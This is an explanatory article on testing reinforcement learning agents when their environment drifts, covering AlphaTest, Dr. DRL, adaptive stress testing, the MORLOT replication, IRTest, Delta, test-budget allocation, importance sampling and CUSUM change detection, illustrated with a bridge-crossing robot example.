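Biagiola and Tonella tested three widely used algorithms: DQN, PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps, and SAC, which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions partly random. The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum (swing a rod upright), MountainCar (rock a weak car back and forth until it can climb a hill) and Acrobot (swing the end of a two-part arm up to a given height). In each changed environment, the agent had three runs, each lasting up to half its original training time. They repeated every search five times.

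For comparison, they also explored at random, picking an environment and then testing others a set distance away to see whether any had the opposite result. The table gives averages for searches over two parameters.

| Task | Algorithm | Frontier pairs, AlphaTest | Frontier pairs, random | Adaptation volume | Anti-regression volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | 5.6 | 0.8 | 29% | 95% |
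| CartPole | SAC | 6.0 | 0.6 | 12% | 86% |
| CartPole | DQN | 5.8 | 6.6 | 27% | 76% |
| Pendulum | PPO | 14.0 | 3.4 | 3.0% | 80% |
| Pendulum | SAC | 8.0 | 0.4 | 5.0% | 85% |
| Pendulum | DQN | 17.0 | 4.0 | 1.4% | 88% |
| MountainCar | PPO | 15.0 | 4.0 | 1.0% | 55% |
| MountainCar | SAC | 43.6 | 7.2 | 0.2% | 82% |
| MountainCar | DQN | 50.4 | 8.0 | 0.4% | 80% |
| Acrobot | PPO | 19.0 | 1.2 | 1.0% | 100% |
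| Acrobot | SAC | 11.0 | 0.8 | 0.9% | 93% |
| Acrobot | DQN | 15.0 | 0.8 | 0.9% | 100% |

AlphaTest found more frontier pairs than random exploration in 11 of the 12 cases, although it covered slightly fewer environments, even counting those it skipped. The skipped environments made up more than half of its total in every case except DQN on CartPole.

The comparison shows that AlphaTest finds more pairs, but not how closely its map matches what the agent can do. In three of the four tasks, the agents could adapt in at most 5% of the range, so random choices usually landed far beyond the frontier. AlphaTest always halves the gap between a success and a failure, so it moves towards the frontier wherever that is. But the researchers didn't train the agents in every cell to establish the true frontier, so they couldn't check the map against it. Some pairs may also include an environment whose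 result AlphaTest inferred.

PPO had the largest adaptation volume in every task except Pendulum. In CartPole, it led DQN by only two percentage points, and its result had a standard deviation of about nine points across the five searches. Biagiola and Tonella say their experiments are too limited to show that PPO adapts better in general.

In MountainCar, PPO adapted to the widest range of changes but also forgot the original task most often. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that DQN and SAC forgot less because they kept learning from stored experience of the original environment, which PPO doesn't use. However, the anti-regression volume is a share of the region each algorithm adapted to. PPO adapted and still remembered the original task in about 0.55% of the whole range (55% of 1.0%), compared with about 0.32% for DQN, so a team that needs both abilities might still prefer PPO.

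The maps can be more useful than the volumes. In the two-parameter version of CartPole, the researchers varied the length of the pole and the friction on the cart. None of the three algorithms could adapt to a pole eight times the original length, but all of them adapted to the highest friction tested. A team could conclude that it needs to watch the pole's length much more closely than the cart's friction.

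### The cost of a search

A single search took between 19 minutes (PPO on CartPole with two parameters) and 27 hours (DQN on Acrobot with four parameters). Each agent had originally trained in less than four minutes.

The 19-minute search trained the agent in about 18 environments, with three runs in each. If every run had used its full allowance of half the original training time, the search would have taken as long as training the original agent 27 times. For an agent that took a week to train, that would be about half a year of computing, although the runs could be done in parallel. The time saved by skipping environments is therefore important. Biagiola and Tonella estimate that running them would have added about 2.5 times the actual search time on average.

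### What an adaptation volume measures

An adaptation volume is a share of the range the testers choose, so it depends on that range. To compare algorithms, Biagiola and Tonella used the smallest range that the search had set for any of them. On that range, PPO adapted in 29% of CartPole's cells and DQN in 27%. When they measured the same agents on each algorithm's own range, the figures were 14% for PPO and 28% for DQN.

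Adding parameters also shrinks the volume. For PPO on CartPole, it was 29% with two parameters, 5% with three and 1.4% with four. This drop doesn't mean that PPO got worse, because an agent that can adapt across half the range of each parameter, regardless of the others, has a volume of 25% with two parameters and 6.25% with four.

Every cell counts equally, so the volume isn't the probability that an agent will adapt after release. A pole eight times as long counts as much as a slightly longer one, although most carts will never carry a pole that long. A team that knows roughly how likely each condition is could weight the cells by those likelihoods.

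Another problem is that the frontier can reflect the environment rather than the agent, as the bridge shows. Under Biagiola and Tonella's criterion, a robot that earned 8.57 per trip at θ = 0.95 has to earn at least 6.86 after the change. The road gives only 6, and the bridge gives 6.86 or more only if θ is at least 0.882. Below that value every robot fails, including the ideal comparator. Above it, a robot that always takes the bridge passes without learning anything. AlphaTest would therefore put the frontier at 0.882 for both the ideal comparator and the robot that always takes the bridge.

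Testers can check for this by training a new agent from scratch in environments where the original failed, to see whether the target is achievable. They can also run a frozen copy of the original in environments where it passed, to see whether it needed to adapt.

### Weak points in the search

AlphaTest assumes that the task gets steadily harder as each parameter moves in one direction. If both directions are hard, as with a pole that could become either longer or shorter, Biagiola and Tonella recommend a separate search for each. Separate searches don't help when parameters interact. Suppose friction slows the cart, which makes a long pole easier to balance. An agent might then fail with a long pole and no friction but succeed with more friction. AlphaTest would record a failure in the second environment without testing it.

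Learning can also go wrong in an easier environment, as it did when DDQN briefly retrained on less slippery ice in the NS-Gym benchmark.

The assumption is even less reliable for regression. When AlphaTest skips an environment because the agent adapted in a harder one, it also copies the regression probability. But an agent doesn't necessarily forget more as conditions get harder. In Biagiola and Tonella's own map for DQN on CartPole, the agent adapted but forgot the original task when friction was low and the pole length was between 1.20 and 1.76. In the region around these settings, it adapted without forgetting.

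Most of the map is interpolated. In the 19-minute search, AlphaTest measured or inferred results for 46 environments on a grid of 10,000 cells, so the map would probably miss a small region where the agent fails. With four parameters, Biagiola and Tonella used a coarser grid of 50 values per parameter. That grid still has 6.25 million cells, and the search for PPO on CartPole covered 655 environments. They acknowledge that the time needed to fill the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They suggest studying two at a time, but that can miss failures that occur only when three parameters change together.

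The distance formula averages over all parameters, so a large gap in one parameter counts for less as parameters are added. The pole masses of 2.05 and 4.0 in the example differ by almost a factor of two, yet their distance is only 0.32. If the search included two more parameters, both unchanged, the distance would be 0.16. Testers who want to locate the frontier with the same precision in every search should also limit the gap in each parameter.

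Three runs per environment is a small sample. If an agent has a 70% chance of adapting in each run, AlphaTest will record a failure about 22% of the time with three runs and about 16% of the time with five. Since AlphaTest skips harder environments after a failure, one unlucky result can affect many cells. In the CartPole example, the two environments in the frontier pair differ by only one run, with one success out of three compared with two.

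Biagiola and Tonella report that using five runs instead of three reduced the standard error of the adaptation volume by 48% on average and increased search time by 71%. Part of the reduction comes from their formula, which divides the standard deviation across repeated searches by the square root of the number of runs per environment. Going from three to five runs therefore lowers the standard error by 23% even if the volumes vary as much as before.

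An agent can also pass by luck. During each run, the researchers tested it after every fifth of its learning time and stopped as soon as it met the target. An agent with a 10% chance of passing any one check by luck has about a 41% chance of passing at least one of five, if the checks are independent. A final test on new episodes would catch many of these cases.

### The frontier depends on how the agent learns

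A longer learning period moves the frontier. Biagiola and Tonella took the algorithm with the smallest adaptation volume in each task and doubled its learning time. The adaptation volume grew by 23% to 47%, while the anti-regression volume shrank by 3% to 21%. The frontier is therefore a limit on what an agent can learn in a given time. It doesn't count failures during learning, so two robots can have the same frontier even if one falls ten times before it adapts and the other falls a hundred times.

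The limit also depends on the learning settings. To protect what the agents already knew, Biagiola and Tonella limited how much PPO's policy could change in each update, and started DQN at the low exploration rate it had reached by the end of its original training. With more exploration, DQN might have adapted to larger changes but also forgotten more.

Later work shows that a different learning method can also move the frontier. *An Intentional Forgetting-Driven Self-Healing Method For Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Haj Yahmed, Bouchoucha and colleagues, 2023) proposed Dr. DRL, which makes an agent forget part of what it knows before it learns new conditions. Before release, Dr. DRL records how active each unit in the agent's neural network is. If the agent later fails because the environment has changed, it gives the least active units small random weights and resumes training. The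 idea is that the most active units hold the main skills, which the agent can adjust, while the others hold details that suited only the old environment.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues tested the same three algorithms on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, and used AlphaTest's parameter ranges to choose changes of different sizes. Ordinary continued learning succeeded in 39% of the combinations of agent and changed environment, and Dr. DRL in 55%. Both succeeded in 35%, only Dr. DRL in 20%, only ordinary learning in 4%, and neither in 41%. They attribute the 4% to Dr. DRL erasing useful information.

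In one MountainCar example, the researchers raised the engine's force from 0.0010 to 0.0012 and gravity from 0.0025 to 0.0040. A DQN agent needed 236 episodes to adapt by ordinary learning and 185 with Dr. DRL. Some of Dr. DRL's overall advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers adjusted two settings that only Dr. DRL has, and did so separately for each task.

The researchers deliberately included both changes that ordinary learning could handle and changes that it couldn't, so these percentages aren't adaptation volumes. The experiment also doesn't test whether AlphaTest locates the frontier correctly. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, and the evidence for AlphaTest still comes mainly from its developers' tests on four small tasks.

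### The route to a changed environment

AlphaTest and Dr. DRL start each test with the agent as it was after its original training. This makes results easier to compare, because what the agent learned in one test can't affect the next. After release, however, an agent faces each new change with everything it has learned so far, and the order of earlier changes can determine whether it adapts.

Suppose the averaging robot, which crosses while its average reward is above 6, has made ten crossings at θ = 0.95 when it goes through one of two sequences:

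- θ stays at 0.95 for another 20 trips and then falls to 0.90. The robot keeps crossing and earns an expected 7.29 per trip, above the target of 6.86.
- θ falls to 0.70 for 20 trips and then rises to 0.90. The robot gives up on the bridge after about 11 crossings. It is still on the road when θ reaches 0.90, so it earns 6 per trip and fails.

The robot passes in one case and fails in the other, even though the program, the final value of θ and the number of trips are the same. AlphaTest would test only a direct change from 0.95 to 0.90 and record a success.

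The speed of a change can also matter. Suppose the robot again starts with ten crossings at θ = 0.95, θ ends at 0.80, and the robot passes if it switches to the road within 200 trips of θ reaching 0.80. The table shows about how many crossings the robot needs before switching, based on expected rewards.

| Route to θ = 0.80 | Crossings at 0.80 before it switches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop | 29 | Pass |
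| Falls by 0.01 at a time, with 10 trips at each value from 0.94 to 0.81 | 147 | Pass |
| Another 140 trips at 0.95, then a sudden drop | 439 | Fail |

The last two routes take the same number of trips, so the difference between them comes from the conditions the robot met on the way. The gradual decline helps because it adds lower rewards to the robot's record before θ reaches 0.80. A different robot might do worse under gradual change. One that erases its record whenever its rewards drop sharply, for example, could respond quickly to a sudden fall but miss a slow one.

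Experiments with neural networks also give reason to expect such effects. The Rainbow agent that Abbas and colleagues studied lost plasticity as it returned to the same games, so the changes an agent has already been through can limit its ability to adapt to the next one. Chua and colleagues point out that many studies of continual learning use abrupt changes between distinct tasks. The toolkit *Plasticine* (2025) includes sudden switches between tasks and gradual changes in how an environment behaves. None of these studies takes copies of the same agent to the same θ by different routes, so the size of these effects in realistic tasks is unknown.

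Testers could extend AlphaTest to measure how the route to an environment affects whether an agent adapts to it. They could take the successful environment from each of several frontier pairs and bring copies of the agent there by a sudden change, by a gradual change, and through a harder environment. Each copy should have the same total experience and the same learning time in the final environment. Five pairs, three routes and three runs for each would take 45 runs, fewer than the roughly 54 in the 19-minute search, although each run would last longer. If a copy failed on one route, that would show that AlphaTest's frontier overstates what an agent with that history can adapt to.

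## Choosing the next test from earlier results

AlphaTest uses earlier results to choose the next value of θ, and lets the agent learn at that value. Most other methods that use earlier results keep θ fixed and vary the agent's starting state or the disturbances it meets, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. They usually test an agent that is no longer learning. These methods can find failures much faster than random testing, but they rely on estimates of which conditions are common or dangerous, and drift can make those estimates wrong.

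### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST), which dates from 2015, treats testing as a reinforcement learning problem. A second learner, the adversary, controls the disturbances in a simulator and earns a reward for making the system under test fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, software that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

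An adversary with enough freedom can nearly always cause a failure. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. AST therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure, which is the sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure and has the highest probability:

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1))

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x when the simulator is in state s. Testers supply p from data or expert knowledge. The adversary's reward is

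- R_E if the simulation ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step

R_E is a nonnegative constant. The miss distance, d, measures how close the simulation came to a failure, which helps the adversary learn from unsuccessful attempts. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward.

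Suppose the bridge has sound planks but stands in the wind. At each of the three steps, a weak gust comes with probability 0.1 and a strong one with probability 0.005. The robot falls if it meets one strong gust or two weak ones in a row. With R_E = 10 and d = 1, the adversary's returns are:

| Disturbances | Result | Probability | Adversary's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm at all three steps | Crosses | 0.717 | −1.33 |
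| Strong gust at the first step | Falls | 0.005 | 4.70 |
| Weak gusts at the first two steps | Falls | 0.010 | 5.39 |

The adversary should learn to send two weak gusts. If R_E were 0, that path would earn −4.61, and the adversary would earn more by leaving the robot alone. The gap between R_E and −d must therefore be large enough to outweigh the low probability of a failure, and rarer failures need a larger gap.

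Many simulators don't reveal their internal state. The ACAS X prototype, for example, was a compiled program with hidden state. Lee and colleagues worked around this by having the adversary choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same events, so a tree search can return to a promising situation by replaying the seeds that led to it, and engineers can reproduce any failure it finds. The researchers searched encounters between two or three simulated aircraft for near mid-air collisions and reported their findings to the developers.

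Replaying seeds works only if the tested system starts each simulation in the same state. With a learning agent, testers would have to restore its parameters and memory before each one, which has the usual drawbacks of resets.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that compares a new system with an old one. It runs both in parallel and rewards the adversary when only the new one fails. Testers could use this to compare two frozen copies of a learning agent, taken before and after an update.

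Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure path is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure path, but not on their sum. In the wind example, the most likely path has a probability of 1%, but the robot falls on 3.4% of crossings because there are several other ways to fall. Koren and colleagues also warn that AST needs accurate models of everything in the scenario, and that the search can settle on a failure that isn't the most likely one.

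Drift can make an accurate model outdated. If weak gusts become half as common, the probability of two in a row falls to 0.25%, and a single strong gust becomes the most likely cause of a fall. An adversary that still uses the old probabilities will keep recommending the wrong test.

### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied AST to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk and found two problems. AST often found collisions that the car couldn't have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into the car while it was stationary, and it kept finding the same kind of failure. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. The car followed a fixed driving algorithm and did not learn.

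Corso and colleagues excluded unavoidable collisions by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances and proper responses to danger. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen share of the simulation. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the original reward. With the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the time steps in most of them. In one collision, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had stepped in front of it.

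This remedy depends on the rules and their settings. Corso and colleagues assumed that the car needed no time to react, and note that such choices affect which failures AST finds. The rules also apply to a car's behavior only once a situation has become dangerous.

To avoid repetition, they gave the adversary a bonus for failures that looked different from earlier ones. They divided each trajectory into n segments, took the centre of each, and measured

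dissimilarity = (1/n) × Σ distance between matching centres

The bonus was proportional to how much a new failure differed, on average, from those already found. The test used two cars and two pedestrians, with a target of 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
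| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the original search had missed. However, pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 cases, because a different trajectory can still be unavoidable. Corso and colleagues left combining the two remedies to later work.

### MORLOT and its replication

AST looks for one kind of event at a time, but a self-driving car has to meet many requirements. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) proposed MORLOT to test several requirements at once. They used it in the CARLA driving simulator to test TransFuser, a driving system with a trained neural network that did not learn during the tests.

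MORLOT builds a sequence of environmental changes while TransFuser drives. At each step it can slightly alter the speed or steering of the vehicle in front, the movement of a pedestrian, the rain, the fog or the lighting. It searches for changes that make TransFuser break any of six requirements: stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, arrive on time and obey traffic lights.

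For each requirement, MORLOT keeps a table that estimates how useful each change is in each situation. It chooses the next change from the table for the unbroken requirement that currently seems closest to being broken. This also divides the test budget among the requirements, directing tests to where the next violation seems most likely.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random changes and two established search methods on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each method had ten four-hour runs per road. MORLOT broke significantly more requirements than any other method. If one run of each were picked at random, MORLOT would beat random changes 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the road and counting ties as half.

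*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 20 runs per method and found no such advantage. The results differed because of an initially undocumented setting in the original software. When it was on, the software ignored the simulator's collision sensors during random testing and counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In many collisions this distance stayed slightly above zero, so the software missed them during random testing. It still counted them for MORLOT, whose code corrected the distance whenever a sensor registered a collision.

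The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Road | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With sensors, random testing did not differ significantly from MORLOT in how many requirements it broke or how quickly. Without sensors, the results matched those in the original paper.

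Giamattei and colleagues also looked into why MORLOT had learned so little. They found that the program stored 19 unrounded values, although Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding the positions and speeds so that similar situations share a table entry. The table gained new entries almost as fast as the test took steps. MORLOT rarely met the same situation twice, so it could hardly use what it had learned.

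The rule for choosing a requirement caused another problem. After MORLOT had caused the easy violations, the rule selected the requirement to avoid hitting fixed objects, because TransFuser often drove close to them. In the replication, MORLOT spent the rest of its time on this requirement without causing a collision.

The researchers then tested whether a better learner would help. They used DQN, whose neural network can recognise similar situations, and gave it the single aim of making TransFuser hit the vehicle in front. DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. Its reward increased as the two vehicles got closer, so it learned to steer the front vehicle towards TransFuser, but this rarely led to a collision on the left turn. Under random testing, the front vehicle mostly kept going straight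 until it hit an obstacle at the start of the curve and blocked the lane.

Even where DQN found more collisions, the extra ones may not reveal many more faults. On all three roads, TransFuser typically failed for the same reason, which was that the front vehicle had stopped partly in its lane.

Learned adversaries may still be useful, but the replication shows that testers should always compare them with random testing, using the same pass criterion for both.

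### Surrogates that adapt during testing

Simulations can be slow, so some methods use a surrogate, a faster model that predicts whether an agent will fail in a given case. A surrogate trained on results from one agent may be wrong about another. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed IRTest, which corrects the surrogate as results come in from the agent under test.

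The surrogate is a neural network that estimates the probability of failure, f(s), for a test case s. IRTest chooses each case in one of two ways:

1. With probability ε, it draws a case at random from the conditions that occur naturally.
2. Otherwise, it keeps drawing cases until it finds one where f(s) is above a threshold, such as 0.5.

The method runs the agent on the chosen case and records whether the agent fails. After every 5,000 tests, it trains the surrogate further on the results and continues testing with the updated predictions.

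Neural networks need a lot of data, so Yang and colleagues also designed a version for when fewer tests can be run. It combines three surrogates, each trained on a different agent, and mainly adjusts how much weight each one gets.

Both versions were tested on three simulated tasks: predators chasing prey, agents moving to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged robot walking over rough ground. The main measure was average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the surrogate ranks real failures above safe cases.

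| Task | One surrogate: start | After 10,000 tests | After 150,000 | Three surrogates: start | After 10,000 tests | After 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.151 |
| Landmarks | 0.119 | 0.213 | 0.592 | 0.468 | 0.541 | 0.658 |
| Walking | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.267 | 0.195 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

After 10,000 tests, the combination was ahead in all three tasks, but it had also been ahead before the first test. One of its three surrogates had been trained on the agent under test, so the method mainly had to identify that surrogate. The experiment therefore shows that IRTest can pick out a good surrogate when it has one, but gives much less evidence about how it would perform on a new agent that resembles none of the old ones.

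In the walking task, without random draws, the share of failures that the surrogate detected fell from 41% to 4% over 150,000 tests, because it received only cases it already rated as dangerous and could not learn about failures elsewhere. When half the draws were random, it still detected 45%.

However, random draws can reduce the share of flagged cases that are real failures. In the predator task, 35% of the cases flagged by the surrogate were real failures when ε was 0, compared with 15% when ε was 0.5. Yang and colleagues recommend moderate values of ε, and found that 0.2 worked best for the version with one surrogate.

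Random draws will eventually reach every kind of failure, but this can take a very long time. If a failure occurs in one natural case in a million and the surrogate misses it, a tester that draws 20% of its tests at random (ε = 0.2) will need about five million tests on average to see it once.

IRTest adapts to differences between agents, which isn't the same as adapting to drift. The agents appear to have been frozen, because the researchers judged each surrogate against 200,000 results they had collected from the tested agent in advance. IRTest also keeps every result in its training data. If θ changed halfway through testing, the surrogate would still learn from outdated failures, much as the averaging robot still counts old crossings.

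### Testing an agent against its own record

The methods described so far search for crashes and broken rules. An agent can also perform badly without any obvious failure, for example when our robot takes the road even though the bridge is strong. To recognise this, testers need to know what a better agent would have done.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, proposed Delta, which creates a competitor from the agent's own test results. It works in two phases:

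1. An existing tool, CureFuzz, searches for starting states in which the agent fails. Delta records everything the agent does, including its successes.
2. Delta trains a second agent, the challenger, on these records alone, without further practice in the environment. It then runs both agents from the same starting states and reports an "optimality bug" whenever the challenger earns more.

Delta also uses earlier results to choose starting states. It slightly alters states that already proved useful, and prioritizes those that lead to unfamiliar situations, give the challenger a large advantage, or make the two agents behave differently.

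He and colleagues tested Delta on five simulated control tasks. The agents had finished training and stayed frozen during the tests. Only the starting states varied, so θ never changed. The researchers repeated each two-hour phase five times. In the first phase, they found between 77 and 1,184 safety failures per run, depending on the task.

The researchers compared three ways of training the challenger. BCQ, which restricts the challenger to actions similar to those in the records, was the most effective. The table gives the results for BCQ. To count distinct bugs, they divided the starting states into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one bug.

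| Task | Agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Optimality bugs | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

The average was 2,518 bugs per task, and He and colleagues report that Delta found 50.2% more than the baseline methods on average.

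A large number of bugs doesn't mean that the tested agent is poor overall, because two agents of equal quality can each do better from some starting states. In Acrobot, Delta found the most bugs although the challenger earned slightly less than the agent on average. Any advantage over the agent, however small, counted as a bug in these experiments, but testers can set a minimum advantage to filter out trivial cases. The bugs in MountainCar were also concentrated, with all 3,752 falling into only 58 cells.

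Delta also assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic. On the bridge, where planks break at random, testers would have to expose both robots to the same breaks or compare their average results over many trips.

The challenger can improve on the agent only where the records contain evidence of something better. Its failure to beat the agent therefore doesn't show that the agent is close to optimal, although He and colleagues argue that it does. In the bridge example, a robot that always crosses at θ = 0.80 loses 0.88 per trip, but its records contain no trips by road. A challenger that can only choose actions similar to those in the records will also cross, so Delta will not detect the loss.

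### Dividing a test budget when failure rates drift

A tester who wants to find as many failures as possible should spend most of the budget where failures are common. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time in configuration A, such as wet planks, and 2% of the time in configuration B, such as dry ones. If the testers run 90 of every 100 tests in A and 10 in B, they find an average of

90 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 9.2 failures

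An even split would find 6. Now suppose the two rates swap. The same division finds

90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.10 = 2.8 failures

which is fewer than half as many as an even split, which still finds 6. The testers may also misread the result. Fewer failures could suggest that the robot has improved, although its average failure rate across the two configurations is the same as before.

The testers will soon notice that A has become safer, because they would expect about 9 failures there and now get about 2. They learn much less about B, where ten tests still have a 35% chance of producing no failures. If they had stopped testing B, they would have no evidence that it had become dangerous.

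How quickly they move their tests to B depends on how they treat old results. Suppose they ran ten batches of 100 tests before the swap and make the same mistake as the averaging robot, estimating each failure rate from all the results so far. B will look more dangerous than A only after about ten more batches, and by then they will have found about 64 fewer failures than if they had reversed the split immediately.

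If they use only the last four batches, B's estimated failure rate will reach A's after about two batches. Using fewer batches makes the estimates respond faster to changes but also makes them less reliable. With only the latest batch, a single failure in B raises its estimated rate to 10%, the same as A's, and there is a 17% chance of exactly one failure even if nothing has changed. With four batches, B would need four failures in 40 tests to reach 10%, which has less than a 1% chance at its old rate.

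A reasonable rule is therefore to reserve a minimum share of tests for every configuration and give recent results more weight. The random draws in IRTest serve a similar purpose. Testers can also increase the share for neglected configurations when they detect a change in the environment. Without a minimum share, MORLOT spent much of its time on one requirement and never found a violation of it.

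The tests can cause a swap if the agent learns from them, because ninety tests in A and ten in B give the robot nine times as much practice in A. Running each test on a fresh copy of the agent prevents this.

### Recovering the natural failure rate

A method that concentrates on dangerous cases produces a failure rate far above the one users will experience. Testers can correct for this if they know how often each condition occurs naturally, p(x), and how often they tested it, q(x). They multiply each failure by the ratio of the two:

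estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × failureᵢ

Here n is the number of tests, and failureᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 otherwise. This is called importance sampling.

Suppose a robot falls only in gusts, and then 30% of the time. Gusts occur on 0.1% of natural trips, but the testers simulate one on 50% of theirs. In 1,000 tests they see about 150 falls, a raw rate of 15%. Each fall has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

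150 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

This is correct, because 30% of 0.1% is 0.03%. It also needs far fewer trips than natural sampling. A thousand ordinary trips would include only about one gust and would have a 74% chance of producing no falls. The testers would need almost 600,000 ordinary trips to get an equally precise estimate.

Yang and colleagues use the same ratio when they adjust the weights of their three surrogates. If c is the share of natural cases that the surrogate flags as dangerous, then

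weight = 1 / (ε + (1 − ε)/c) for flagged cases, and 1/ε for the rest

With ε = 0.5 and a surrogate that flags exactly the gusts, c is 0.001, and the weights are about 0.002 for gusts and 2 for calm air. If the robot also fell once in calm air, that fall would count as much as 1,000 falls in gusts and raise the estimate from 0.03% to about 0.23%. A smaller ε makes such jumps larger, and with ε = 0 the testers can't estimate the failure rate in unflagged cases.

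A low estimate can also hide how little the testers know about calm conditions. If they see no falls in 500 calm tests, the true fall rate in calm conditions could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. Nearly all natural trips are calm, so the overall rate could be about 20 times the estimate.

Drift causes a different error. Suppose natural gusts have become more common and now occur on 1% of trips. The true failure rate is now 0.3%, but testers who still use the old p(x) will get 0.03%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests only makes the wrong estimate look more precise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that testers can't observe the natural distribution directly in practice, and they estimate it from earlier test data. That estimate can also go out of date.

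Testers can reuse earlier results after the environment changes if they have recorded the failure rate separately for each condition. Suppose a robot falls on 30% of trips in gusts, and new measurements show that gusts now occur on 1% of trips. The testers can calculate that the robot will fall in gusts on 0.3% of all trips, without repeating any tests. This works only if the 30% still holds. If the gusts have also become stronger and now knock the robot over 60% of the time, the true figure is 0.6%. Testers can find out how often gusts occur by counting them, but they would have to run new tests in the stronger wind to find out how often the robot now falls.

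## Detecting that the environment has changed

Old test results apply only while the environment stays as it was during testing, so testers need to detect when it changes. The easiest evidence to collect is the data an agent already produces in ordinary operation, such as which planks held and which trips ended in the river. Testers can run a stationarity test once on a stored record of this data to decide whether the environment changed at any point in it. Online change-point detection monitors the data as it arrives and raises an alarm as soon as the evidence for a change is strong enough.

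The two approaches need different measures of error. A stationarity test at the 5% level wrongly reports a change in 5% of the records in which nothing changed. That may be acceptable for a single analysis, but a team that runs such a test every week will average 2.6 false alarms a year in an unchanging environment. For an online detector, the useful measures are the average time between false alarms and the detection delay, which is the time from a change to the alarm.

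### The cumulative-sum detector

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Suppose the testers know that θ was 0.95 and want to detect a fall to 0.80. After each step on the bridge, they update the score:

evidence = ln(probability of the outcome at 0.80 / probability of the outcome at 0.95)

new score = max(0, old score + evidence)

A safe step adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17 nats to the score and a fall adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 nats, where the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. One fall therefore counts for about as much as eight safe steps. Because the score never drops below zero, a long run of safe crossings can't build up a large negative score that delays a later alarm. The robot that averages all its past rewards does have this delay, because its earlier safe crossings keep the average high.

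Once θ has fallen to 0.80, the average evidence per step is

0.80 × (−0.172) + 0.20 × 1.386 = 0.140 nats

The alarm threshold is ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, so the score takes roughly 6.91 / 0.140 = 49 steps to reach it. Because a fall ends a crossing early, a crossing at θ = 0.80 averages 2.44 steps, and 49 steps take about 20 crossings. The robot loses 0.88 per crossing compared with taking the road, or about 18 in total.

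These figures are approximations. They assume that the testers know both values of θ, and they ignore how far the last fall carries the score past the threshold. Individual delays also vary widely around the average.

A higher threshold makes false alarms less frequent but delays the detection of real changes. For this detector, a threshold of ln A guarantees an average of at least A steps between false alarms, and the true average is usually longer.

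| Threshold | Guaranteed average between false alarms | Approximate delay after a fall to 0.80 | Reward lost during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | 100 steps (35 crossings) | 33 steps (14 crossings) | 12 |
| ln 1,000 | 1,000 steps (351 crossings) | 49 steps (20 crossings) | 18 |
| ln 10,000 | 10,000 steps (3,506 crossings) | 66 steps (27 crossings) | 24 |

Making the guarantee ten times longer therefore reduces reward by only about 6 units per real change. An alarm can also prevent far more loss than it causes. In the 200-trip test, the averaging robot lost 88 units after the bridge weakened because it never switched. It would have lost about 22 if it had erased its record at the alarm.

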